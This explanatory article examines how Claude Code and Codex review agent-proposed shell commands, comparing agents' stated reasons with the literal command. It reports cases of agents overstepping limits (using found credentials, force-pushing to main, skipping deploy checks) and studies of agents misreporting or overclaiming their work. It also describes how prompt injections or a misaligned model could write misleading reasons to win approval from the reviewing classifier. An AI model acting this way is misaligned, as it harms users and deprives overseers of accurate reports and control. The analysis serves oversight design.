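# Stated reasons and whole-command review in command-line coding agents

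## What happens between an agent proposing a shell command and the command running?

A command-line coding agent is a program that lets a language model work in a developer's terminal. The developer types a request, and the model reads files, edits code and proposes shell commands, which are the text commands a person would type to run tests, install packages or delete files. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two such agents. A shell command can destroy data or send it to a stranger, so both products require a review of at least some commands before they run.

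Designs differ in what the reviewer reads. In some, the agent attaches a short text, called a stated reason, to the command. In Claude Code, this is a description of what the command does; in Codex, it is a justification for running the command outside the usual limits. In whole-command review, the reviewer judges the literal command string instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

### From tool call to shell

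The command is `npm test`, which makes the npm package manager run whatever test script the project defines. The model cannot run it, because a model only produces text. The program around it, the harness, receives that text, applies permission rules and runs commands. For the harness to know what the model wants done, the model writes its request in a fixed structure, a tool call. Anthropic's reference page for hooks (small programs that users can plug into Claude Code) shows the record a hook receives for this command. Its core looks like this:

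```json
{
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": {
    "command": "npm test",
    "description": "Run test suite"
  }
}
```

The full record also includes a time limit, a flag for running in the background, the working directory and some session details. The model wrote both the command and the description, which are separate fields of one object.

Hooks get the call before any prompt appears. A hook can stop it by exiting with code 2. Anthropic's sample script pulls out the command field and blocks anything that begins with `rm`, the delete command, without ever looking at the description. (A hook that crashes, or exits with code 1, blocks nothing by default, which is a trap for anyone who writes one to enforce a policy.)

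Claude Code then checks the permission rules in order: deny, ask, allow. The first match decides, according to Anthropic's permissions documentation. An allow rule is a stored pattern that lets matching commands run without a new approval. The harness enforces all of these rules, so an instruction in the user's prompt can change what the model attempts but not what Claude Code permits. A rule for shell commands matches the command text after the harness has split compound commands at operators such as `&&` and removed a few wrappers, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. Deny and ask rules can also match the value of another field, which would seem to include the description. Allow rules have no such option because, according to Anthropic, one parameter value would not establish that the call is safe overall, so an agent cannot get a command past these rules by wording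 its description well.

Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, that normally run without a prompt. `npm test` is not on the list, so if no rule covers it and the session is in Manual mode, the user sees a permission prompt. Under the title "Bash command", the documented prompt puts Claude's description ("Run the test suite") first and `npm test` beneath it, followed by a notice that the user has to approve the command. Below that, the user can approve once, approve and save a rule for `npm test *`, approve and switch to auto mode (which passes later decisions to a classifier), or refuse.

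Saving the rule has the broadest effect. Claude Code writes it to a settings file, normally at the root of the git repository, and from then on `npm test` with any arguments runs there without a prompt, even in later sessions. The user has approved a pattern that doesn't include the command's description, so a later matching command can run with a different description that nobody has to read. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

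Commands can also run in a sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on the files and networks that a command and any process it starts can reach. Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on. Once they do, the default settings let sandboxed shell commands run without a prompt, because the limits take the place of the user's approval. The `npm test` prompt would then normally not appear. An ask rule for a particular command, such as `git push`, still forces a prompt.

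OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox mode, which sets what a command can technically do, from its approval policy, which sets when Codex must stop and ask. By default, a local command has no network access and can write only inside the active workspace. Under the standard preset, `npm test` therefore runs without approval. If the tests need the network, the agent has to ask for approval. It gives its justification in an escalation request, which is a request to run a command outside the sandbox.

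Once a command is approved, by whatever means, the harness passes the command string to the shell without the stated reason. If the model had written "Run the test suite" next to `rm -rf build`, the shell would still delete the build folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's AI reviewer, makes the same distinction. It groups tool-call descriptions with the agent's prose and calls the rest the "executable payload".

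The description is optional. A sample hook in a 2025 copy of Anthropic's hooks guide logs each command with its description and writes "No description" where the field is empty. The wording is not fixed either. Anthropic's examples describe `npm test` as both "Run test suite" and "Run the test suite". That difference is harmless, but the shell does not check the description, so it would not catch a harmful difference.

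### Four texts a reviewer may see

The documented prompt puts three kinds of text in front of the reviewer, and until recently a keypress added a fourth.

| Text | Where it comes from | In the `npm test` case |
|---|---|---|
| Literal command | The agent's model | `npm test` |
| Stated reason | The agent's model | "Run the test suite" |
| Harness's explanation of the prompt | The harness | "This command requires approval" |
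| Explanation on request | A model, after the reviewer pressed a key | Not available since September 2026 |

Only the literal command determines what the machine does. The harness's explanation covers why the prompt appeared and may contain very little about the command. It has become somewhat more informative in places. According to a March 2026 entry in Anthropic's changelog, when a hook forces a confirmation, the prompt now shows whether the hook came from the user's settings, a plugin or a skill (an add-on set of instructions), which can help a reviewer work out which policy the command triggered. The agent does not write the harness's explanation, so it cannot slant it. But the explanation appears on the same screen as the agent's description, also in plain English, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the agent's claim "Run the test suite" for a finding by the harness.

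In versions of Claude Code before v2.1.257, pressing Ctrl+E at a Bash or PowerShell prompt showed a model-generated explanation of the command, according to Anthropic's documentation of keyboard shortcuts. *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists the feature's removal among the breaking changes in v2.1.257 and dates that release to 1 September 2026. The description comes with the proposal automatically, whereas the Ctrl+E explanation appeared only when a reviewer had already decided that the command needed explaining. A model generated both, so either could be wrong about the command.

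A Claude Code user who does not understand a proposed command can currently ask about it by refusing the command and attaching the question as a comment. The harness passes the comment to the model as the reason for the denial, and the model carries on working, so it should respond with an explanation. A comment attached to an approval reaches the model only after the command has run, so a question asked that way cannot be answered beforehand.

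### Who reviews, and what they are looking for

Fixed rules, a person, or an AI model can review a proposed command. Fixed rules, including most hooks, compare the command with patterns. A person reads the approval prompt and also remembers what they asked the agent to do, information that the patterns don't contain. An AI reviewer is a separate model call that approves or denies the action in place of a person, based on the information its designers give it. Claude Code's auto mode uses an AI reviewer. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default, but a setting can send them to a reviewer agent instead.

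The reviewers usually work in sequence. Anthropic says that in auto mode, the ordinary allow rules pass most actions before they reach the classifier. Codex's reviewer agent handles only actions that already need approval, and anything that stays inside the sandbox runs without an extra check. A person or an AI reviewer therefore judges only the actions that remain after much of the obviously routine work has been let through.

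What should they be trying to catch? Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent is working on the user's actual goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges how far the effects of an action will spread. It treats a shared resource as a test copy, or someone else's branch as its own.
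- **Prompt injection.** Text planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output redirects the agent from the user's task to an attacker's.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the post that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

Most of the concrete evidence in the post concerns the first cause. Anthropic's internal incident log includes three cases it attributes to overeagerness: an agent deleted remote git branches after misinterpreting an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster, and a third attempted migrations against a production database. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour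 and honest mistakes because those were the failures it had examples of. For all four causes, though, its answer is to block the action.

Even `npm test` could go wrong in each of these ways. If the tests fail because they need a database password, an overeager agent might find one in a configuration file and rerun them with it. If the test script wipes its database before running the tests, an agent might propose it after mistaking a database the whole team uses for a local one. An agent might also read a file containing an instruction to change the test script so that it uploads the user's credentials, and make that change before proposing to run the tests. A misaligned agent could make the same edit without being instructed to. In the last three cases, the approval prompt could show the same description, "Run the test suite", and the same command, `npm test`, as it would for a harmless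 run, and both would be accurate but incomplete.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

A reviewer's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

In a hypothetical month, an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. The reviewer blocks 16 of the dangerous commands and misses the other 4. It also blocks 49 of the harmless ones.

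- False-negative rate: 4 / 20 = 20%
- False-positive rate: 49 / 980 = 5%

Of the 65 commands the reviewer blocked, 49 were harmless. About three out of four blocks were therefore unnecessary, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%, because that rate is a share of all harmless commands, not of blocked commands. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. This reviewer got 947 of 1,000 decisions right, while a reviewer who approved everything would get 980 right without stopping any harmful commands.

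The two rates also trade off against each other, as Anthropic's figures for its own classifier show. A fast first filter, instructed to err towards blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. When a slower second pass re-examined the actions it flagged, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out.

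The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and is fairly reliable for that population. The 17% comes from 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine, giving a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Those 52 were also actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier's performance on those is unknown.

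For human reviewers, the post reports only that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic connects this with approval fatigue, the decline in attention after many routine prompts. The approval rate doesn't establish the users' false-positive or false-negative rate. Their false-negative rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every command they approved was harmless, to 100%, if they approved every dangerous command.

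## What does a stated reason tell a reviewer, and when can it be believed?

The literal command and the stated reason answer different questions, and some of what a reviewer needs to know is in neither. An agent might propose this command:

```
git push --force origin HEAD:main
```

with the reason "Publish the rebased branch so CI can run". Git stores a project's history as a chain of saved snapshots called commits. `HEAD` is the commit the developer currently has open, `origin` is the usual name for the team's shared repository, and `main` is the usual name for the branch everyone builds on. CI, or continuous integration, is a service that runs tests on newly pushed code.

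| Reviewer's question | Where the answer is | Answer for this push |
|---|---|---|
| What does it change? | Command | The branch `main` |
| Which flags alter its behaviour? | Command | `--force`, which replaces the branch even if commits drop out of it |
| Where does the data go? | Command | The repository configured as `origin` |
| What is it for? | Reason | Getting CI to run |
| Why now? | Reason | The agent has just rebased the branch |
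| Why outside the sandbox? | Reason | Only implied: a push needs the network |
| Did the user agree to it? | Neither | The user's own messages may show it |
| What state is the system in? | Neither | `main` may hold commits that `HEAD` lacks |

A reviewer may need to look up some details of a command. For example, `origin` is a nickname for an address stored in the repository's configuration. The details in a stated reason, however, are only claims.

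A reviewer can most easily go wrong on consent, because an agent can write "the user asked for this" whether or not it is true. A human reviewer can check that claim against memory, but an AI reviewer has to find the permission in the user's messages. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, its classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. One such remark was "Clean up the PR" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a branch), which does not mention force-pushing.

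### A true reason for a harmful push

Rebasing a branch rewrites its commits so that they start from a different point in the project's history, usually a newer one. Suppose the agent rebased the user's feature branch onto `main` this morning, and a colleague has added two commits to `main` since then. The agent's stated reason is entirely true, and CI runs after the push, but the push replaces `main` with a history that lacks the colleague's commits.

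The reason also makes `--force`, the most alarming part of the command, look ordinary. Rebasing gives commits new identities, so the shared repository normally rejects a plain push of a branch it already holds in its old form, and developers routinely force-push their own branches after a rebase. To a reader who knows this, "rebased branch" is an innocent explanation for `--force`. But the command ends with `main`, the branch to be overwritten, and the reason leaves that out. A fuller reason would be "Replace main with the rebased branch, dropping any commits that branch lacks, so CI can run", and most users would probably refuse that.

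The short reason is still useful, though, to a reviewer who reads it alongside the command. The command alone could be deliberate, since someone working alone may want to overwrite their own `main`. But the agent's stated purpose is to get CI to run on a feature branch, and writing to `main` looks like more than that requires. The reviewer can notice this mismatch only by comparing the purpose with the destination. If the feature branch is called `login-form` and CI runs on feature branches, `git push --force-with-lease origin HEAD:login-form` would be enough, and git would refuse the push if someone else had changed that branch since the last fetch.

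Neither text shows the colleague's two commits. If nobody had changed `main` since the rebase, the same push would have discarded nothing, though it would still have put the feature branch's code on `main` without a merge. Anthropic's default rules for auto mode block force-pushing over history and pushing directly to `main`, with an exception for pushing to the session's working branch. Applying these rules doesn't require knowing whether the push would discard commits.

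### The reason under each cause of danger

How far to trust a reason depends on which of Anthropic's four causes is behind the dangerous action.

An overeager agent isn't trying to hide what it is doing, so its stated reason may reveal the problem. In one incident in Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error and then searched environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. The command might look like any other text search, but an honest reason such as "Find another token because this one was rejected" would show what the agent was planning. In another incident, a deploy command failed a pre-check and the agent retried with a flag that skips verification. An honest reason such as "Retry the deploy without the failing check" would give the reviewer good grounds for refusing. The reviewer may still miss the problem, because overeager actions look like reasonable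 problem-solving, as Anthropic warns, and the reasons for them will tend to sound reasonable too.

When the agent is mistaken, its reason repeats the mistake. An agent that takes a colleague's branch for its own will sincerely write "Delete my old test branch". The command and the reason come from the same false belief, so their agreement is no reassurance, and someone has to check the system itself. *StateMirror* (2026), a study of hallucinated tool calls, shows how much work this can take. It screened 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, for candidate calls. Two authors then judged each candidate against the exact state of the workspace and the full history of the run, and a third annotator settled disagreements. They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls. All of these calls had failed when executed or been rejected by the harness, so there was at least an error to investigate,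 whereas deleting the wrong branch produces no error.

A prompt injection can supply the reason along with the command. In one of Anthropic's examples, a file contains an instruction to post `.env`, which typically holds passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation". A hijacked agent might then give the reason "Validate the environment configuration". The agent may not be lying, because it may have accepted the pretext itself, but the reviewer still reads the attacker's cover story.

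A misaligned model would choose its reason for the effect on the reviewer. The more the reviewer relies on reasons, the more such a model gains by writing a good one. (The risk that an agent talks an AI reviewer into approval is why Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its classifier.)

Under any of these causes, a reason that admits something awkward ("this will overwrite main") deserves more belief than one that reassures ("this is safe"), because an agent that wants approval gains nothing from the admission. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, offers a little evidence for this. It compared the builders' final reports with the recorded actions, files and test feedback. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 such admissions, the true rate of contradiction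 could be as high as about 13%, and the reports described work already done rather than proposed commands.

### How much should a plausible reason reassure?

Some invented numbers show roughly how much a reason could be worth. Suppose 1% of the requests that reach a reviewer are dangerous, and that the reason looks wrong in 40% of the dangerous requests and 2% of the safe ones (agents sometimes describe harmless commands badly). Out of 10,000 requests:

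| | Reason looks wrong | Reason looks plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Safe | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 238 | 9,762 | 10,000 |

A wrong-looking reason is a strong warning, since it raises the risk that a request is dangerous from 1% to about 17% (40/238). A plausible reason is only weak reassurance, because it lowers the risk to about 0.6% (60/9,762) and 60 of the 100 dangerous requests come with one.

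The ratio of the two rates determines how much a wrong-looking reason changes the risk. Here it is 40% / 2% = 20, and multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 99 by 20 gives 20 to 99, which is the same 17%. If the reason looks wrong in 2% of dangerous requests as well, the ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 1% whatever the reviewer reads. An attacker could push the ratio lower still. If every dangerous request came from a hijacked agent that wrote unusually polished reasons, so that only 1% of them looked wrong, a reason that looked wrong would lower the risk from 1% to 0.5%.

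The 1% is not based on a measurement. The nearest figure comes from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions. Of 355,942 tool calls, 0.3% matched patterns for irreversible commands such as forced pushes, hard resets and recursive deletes. The share of dangerous commands could be higher or lower, because the patterns match some harmless commands, such as deleting a build folder, and miss some harmful ones, such as uploading a password. The 0.3% is also a share of all tool calls, including those that would never reach a reviewer. With 0.3% in place of 1%, a wrong-looking reason would raise the risk to about 6%.

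The 40% is an average over causes. Suppose that of 100 dangerous requests, 60 come from overeager agents, 30 from honest mistakes and 10 from hijacked agents, and that the reason looks wrong in 36, 3 and 1 of them respectively. The 60 requests with plausible reasons are then 24 overeager, 27 mistaken and 9 hijacked. Mistakes and hijackings make up 40% of all the dangerous requests but 60% of those with plausible reasons. A reviewer who has learned from experience that odd reasons precede trouble has probably learned it mostly from overeager agents, so the lesson won't transfer well to mistaken or hijacked ones.

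### When the reason costs attention

The calculation so far treats the reason as free. In practice it competes with the command for the reviewer's attention.

Suppose reading the command catches 60% of dangerous requests, the stated reason looks wrong in 40% of them, and the two are independent. A reviewer who always reads both, and refuses if either looks wrong, misses 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of dangerous requests and catches the other 76%.

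Now suppose a plausible reason makes the reviewer skip the command half the time. The reason still catches 40%. For the other 60%, the reviewer reads half the commands and catches 60% of the dangerous ones among those:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.58

That is 58%, slightly worse than the 60% from reading every command without reasons. To break even, the reviewer has to read the command in about 56% of the cases where the reason looks plausible.

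The break-even point is sensitive to how informative the reasons are. If the reason looks wrong in only 20% of dangerous requests, the reviewer has to read the command behind 83% of the plausible reasons to break even. At 2%, where the reasons are uninformative, the reviewer has to read 99%.

Independence is the assumption I would expect to fail first in a less tidy example, and it can fail in either direction.

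If the reason looks wrong only for requests that reading the command would have caught anyway, it can't improve detection. A reviewer who reads both still catches 60%, and one who skips half the commands that come with plausible reasons catches only 50%. In the force-push example, however, the stated purpose makes the destination look suspicious, so reading both could catch more than the 76% expected if the two checks were independent.

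The comparison also favors the reviewer without reasons, because it assumes that this reviewer reads every command. If fatigue reduces that to 70%, the catch rate is 42%. Adding reasons would then help even if the reviewer read only 35% of the commands with plausible reasons, since the catch rate would still be about 53%. However, refusing every request with an odd reason produces a false-positive rate of at least 2%.

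### Do agents' accounts match their actions?

No study found so far measures how often the one-line reasons attached to shell commands are accurate. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from longer texts that agents write after doing the work.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents matched the changes. The score used three cues: whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, whether the types of file it mentions really changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. It showed a high mismatch in 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. But on 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the score found only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the mismatches it flagged were false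 alarms. It also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate, so the 1.7% is weak evidence of how common mismatches are.

The team classified the mismatches in 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. In 22.0%, it understated the scope of the changes, as the force-push reason does. The mix varied a lot by agent. Understated scope was the problem in 41.9% of the Codex cases, while changes that were claimed but not made accounted for 74.0% of GitHub Copilot's. A reason for a single command can less easily claim invented work, because the command is right beside it, but it can still easily leave something out.

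*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It used CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, to measure how similar descriptions were to the code changes, and agents' descriptions scored about the same as human-written ones (0.94 against 0.93). But similarity is a weak test of accuracy. "Publish the rebased branch so CI can run" is close in topic to the force-push it accompanies, without saying that the push is forced. When Gong and colleagues used a different similarity model to detect mismatches, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only 8% of its flags on the labelled sample were correct.

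The results for end-of-task reports are worse. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat sessions with the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). The rate per claim is a closer comparison with one-line reasons, because a report makes several claims and a reason makes one or two. Roughly one claim in five was unfaithful, as implied by the precision and recall given for a detector tested on 2,356 of the reports' claims.

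Most of these errors are of a kind that can't occur in reasons attached to shell commands, so the one-in-five rate, which would be alarming for such reasons, doesn't carry over to them. In a separate set of 339 claims that the agent retracted or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. An agent that has not yet run a command has no results to overstate. Only 13 of the claims, about 4%, misreported which actions the agent had taken or what they had changed.

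Some errors in agents' reports would also appear in their stated reasons. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository). A reason such as "Push the merge to the pull request" would have contained the same error in advance, and a reviewer could have caught it only by checking the command's destination and knowing where the pull request's branch was. In another case, an agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings, but the interface kept requesting 100. The "so CI can run" part of a reason is a similar prediction, and it can be wrong even when the description of the command is right.

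Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested omission more directly. They had twelve models review sets of files and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary tasks and weaker evidence about a one-sentence reason for a single command. They do suggest that an agent required to account for its work may still leave out the parts that reflect badly on it.

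Developers notice some of this in real use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent reported inaccurately on its own work in 22.58% of these episodes and went beyond the requested scope in 10.20%. Both figures cover only problems that developers noticed and complained about, so they leave out misleading accounts that nobody questioned. The data also overlap with those of Yang and colleagues and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, because all three teams used SWE-chat, where most sessions come from Claude Code.

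Statements that agents make before acting are closer to a stated reason. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover a plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. When an agent proposes a command in the same tool call as the reason, it can't abandon the command in between, but it can still abandon the purpose, for example by installing a package "so the tests can run" and then never running the tests.

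The closest analogue to an agent's description of a command comes from *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), in which language models played poker and stated each decision in a fixed tag before making the move. The move contradicted the tag in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. (When software inferred the decision from the models' free text instead, the measured rate was 22% to 26% for two of these models, largely because the software picked out the wrong phrase.) This suggests that agents rarely announce one action and take another, at least when they have no motive to deceive. But the paper is a single-author preprint about a card game, and the tag had only four possible values. A description of a command can also be incomplete in a way that a tag like "fold" can't, for example by leaving out the branch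 in a git command.

### Is the stated reason the agent's actual reason?

Wang found more problems in the step from reasoning to decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity (roughly, its chance of winning) at 42%, restated a rule to raise with anything above about 22%, and then called. Its stated decision matched its move but didn't follow from its stated reasons. Haiku misapplied its stated rule in 13.9% of decisions, and instructing it to apply the rule mechanically reduced that to 6.8%.

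Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A common test adds a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out a cause. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments of this type by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which models frequently used a hint without mentioning it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes other tests, which insert a mistake into the reasoning or replace it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it.

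Findings are mixed on how faithful models' stated reasoning is. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were substantially more faithful than other models. But the comparison used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. According to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task.

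That last condition counts against one-line reasons, because the command works just as well without one. In the Claude Code record for `npm test`, the description comes after the command. If the model writes the fields in that order, the description cannot have influenced the command. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) makes the similar point that agents' rationales for using a tool may be plausible justifications after the fact. The hint experiments used long reasoning about set questions, so their results don't show how often one-line reasons leave out an influence. But a prompt injection could also change what an agent does and go unmentioned, as some hints did. An agent that had read "force-push to main" in a planted file could give CI as its reason and never mention the file.

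A reviewer often doesn't need to know the agent's true motive. If a command is harmless and fits what the user asked for, it matters little whether the agent gave the wrong reason for choosing it. A reviewer who refuses the force-push because publishing a branch doesn't require writing to `main` is right whether or not CI was the agent's real reason. The motive matters more when a command could be fine or not depending on its purpose, such as reading a credentials file. The user's request is then a better guide to whether the purpose is legitimate than the agent's stated reason.

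## How does Codex ask for a reason?

OpenAI designed Codex so that the agent gives a reason when it requests to run a command outside the sandbox, and generally only then. The agent writes the reason in a field called `justification` and uses another field to make the request itself. OpenAI develops Codex in a public repository, so its pull requests show when these fields appeared and how they changed.

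### How the fields developed

In the summer of 2025, Codex had three approval policies. Under `untrusted`, the harness asked the user about most commands, apart from a short list of safe ones. Under `on-failure`, it ran commands in the sandbox and, when one failed, asked the user whether to retry it outside. Under `never`, it didn't ask. None of these policies let the model request anything itself.

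Dylan (2025), in *[approval_policy] Add OnRequest approval_policy*, added a fourth approval policy, `on-request`, on 5 August 2025 (pull request #1865). It was meant to "tell the model about the sandbox, and let it decide" when to leave the sandbox. The shell tool got two new fields for this: `with_escalated_permissions`, which is true or false, and `justification`, which holds a sentence. The approval prompt already had room for a reason, but the harness had left it empty for newly proposed shell commands. After the change, it put the model's sentence there.

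The new policy also changed what happens when the sandbox stops a command. Under `on-failure`, the harness reports the failure to the user. Under `on-request`, it returns the error to the model, and the user learns of it only if the model requests approval.

Dylan reported that the design worked well in some local testing without any prompt tuning, and gave no separate argument for the justification field. In the first version's note on `justification`, OpenAI told the model to fill it in only if `ask_for_escalated_permissions` was true, but no field had that name. In read-only mode, the tool's instructions also called for both fields, but the formal list of fields omitted them.

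On 11 November 2025, *Add unified exec escalation handling and tests* (#6492) added the same two fields to `exec_command`, a newer tool that runs commands in a terminal session. A colleague reviewing the change asked whether anyone had evaluated the model with the escalation parameter. pakrym-oai (2025), who wrote the change, merged it the same day, and no published result of such an evaluation has turned up. One edit made during review changed "should not ask" to "cannot ask" in the error the model receives if it asks for escalated permissions under any policy other than `on-request`.

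*refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead* (#7750) soon replaced the true-or-false field with `sandbox_permissions`, which takes a named value. The stated purpose was to allow finer requests later, such as a request from a read-only session for a sandbox that permits writes. The pull request's number dates it to late 2025, between #6758, which added an approval protocol in mid-November (Lin (2025), in *[app-server] feat: add v2 command execution approval flow*), and #8751, from early January 2026.

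The newest full definition found is the one from #7750:

| Field | Values | What OpenAI tells the model |
|---|---|---|
| `sandbox_permissions` | `use_default` (the default) or `require_escalated` | Use `require_escalated` to ask to run without sandbox restrictions |
| `justification` | Free text | Give one sentence on why "we want to run this command", only with `require_escalated` |

Codex has since gained at least one more value. *How do permissions work in Codex?*, a third-party explanation that was online in June 2026, lists `with_additional_permissions` among the values that make Codex prompt the user. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation for programs that connect to Codex, also describes an experimental list of additional permissions for a single command. Codex therefore seems to support the finer requests foreseen in #7750, at least experimentally.

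The harness code does not require a justification. It checks only whether the model has requested to leave the sandbox when deciding if approval is needed, so a missing or useless reason doesn't block a request. Several of OpenAI's tests send an escalation request with no justification and expect the ordinary approval prompt.

### A request to run `npm install`

Suppose a user asks Codex to get a JavaScript project running, but the packages the project needs are missing. The command `npm install` downloads them from the internet. Commands in Codex's default sandbox have no network access, so the download would fail.

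The model can reach the approval prompt in two ways. It can foresee the problem, which OpenAI made easy in #1865 by listing `npm install` among the commands that need escalation. Or it can try the command in the sandbox, get the error back and propose the command again with the extra fields. Either way, it ends up sending something like this (the wording of the justification is invented):

```json
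{
  "command": "npm install",
  "sandbox_permissions": "require_escalated",
  "justification": "npm needs network access to download the project's packages."
}
```

In August 2025, the second line would have been `"with_escalated_permissions": true`.

The harness first checks the approval policy. If the policy is `never`, for example, the harness rejects the call, tells the model that it cannot ask for approval, and shows the user nothing. Under `on-request`, it then checks the user's stored rules. If a rule allows `npm install`, the command runs outside the sandbox immediately, and nobody reads the justification. If no rule decides whether the command can run, the harness asks the user.

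OpenOxide's *Approval Flow*, an independent reading of the source code of several coding agents, describes a prompt that shows the justification first, in italics after the label "Reason:". The command appears below it, preceded by a `$` and coloured as shell code. The user can approve once, approve and not be asked again about commands that begin the same way, or refuse and tell Codex what to do differently. As in Claude Code's prompt, the agent's account comes before the command.

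If the user approves, `npm install` runs without the sandbox. The justification, "npm needs network access", is true but leaves out most of what the user is granting. `require_escalated` also lifts the limits on which files the command can write, and npm can run scripts that come with the packages it installs. A request for network access alone would match the stated reason more closely, which is the main advantage of the newer permission values for a reviewer.

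An approval can outlast the reason given for it, as with Claude Code's saved rules. When a user approves a request for the whole session, the harness stores the command, working directory and sandbox setting, but not the justification.

### When the model should ask, and what it should write

OpenAI gives the model fuller directions in its general instructions, which Codex sends along with the user's request. OpenAI's pull request #3822, which falls between the August and November changes, rewrote the part about approvals. Under `on-request`, the model should ask for approval when:

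- a command has to write to a directory that the sandbox protects, such as tests that write to `/var`
- it needs to open a graphical program, such as a browser
- a command needs the network, for example to install packages
- an important command has failed because of the sandbox
- it is about to do something potentially destructive, such as `rm` or `git reset`, that the user did not explicitly ask for.

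In all these cases, the model should first consider alternatives that don't need approval, but it should also not let the sandbox deter it from attempting the user's task. OpenAI acknowledges that each approval request pauses the work until the user answers. The two instructions are in tension, so the model has to decide how hard to look for an alternative before asking.

The model should write one short sentence, which OpenAI describes in two ways. In the field's definition, the sentence should explain why "we" want to run the command, but in the general instructions it should explain why the model needs escalated permissions. For `npm install`, "Install the project's dependencies" would fit the definition, and "The sandbox blocks the download" would fit the general instructions.

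The difference matters more for the force-push discussed earlier. "Publish the rebased branch so CI can run" gives a purpose that a reviewer can compare with the command. "Pushing needs network access" would satisfy the general instructions just as well but be nearly useless to a reviewer, because it is true of every push, including one that overwrites `main`. We found no count of how often Codex's justifications take each form.

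The most specific instruction is about where the model should put its explanation. When a command has failed because of the sandbox, the model should always go straight to the escalation fields, without messaging the user first. At the time of #7750, two of the three sets of instructions it changed had this wording. In the third, which was softer, the model should prefer asking through the tool to asking in ordinary language.

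OpenAI doesn't explain the rule in the pull request, but the rule has some practical advantages. If the agent wrote "May I install the packages?" in the conversation, the user's "yes" would not lift the sandbox, so the harness would have to ask again. With the fields, the user gets one question, with the reason shown beside the exact command. The drawback is that the explanation shrinks to a sentence. The agent has no room to mention that it also considered installing a single package, or that the project has a vendored copy of the packages that would work offline. A user who wants to discuss those options has to refuse the command first.

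### Commands that need no reason

The model gives its reason when it asks to leave the sandbox, so commands that stay inside come without one. This fits the sandbox's purpose, which OpenAI describes in its documentation as reducing approval fatigue.

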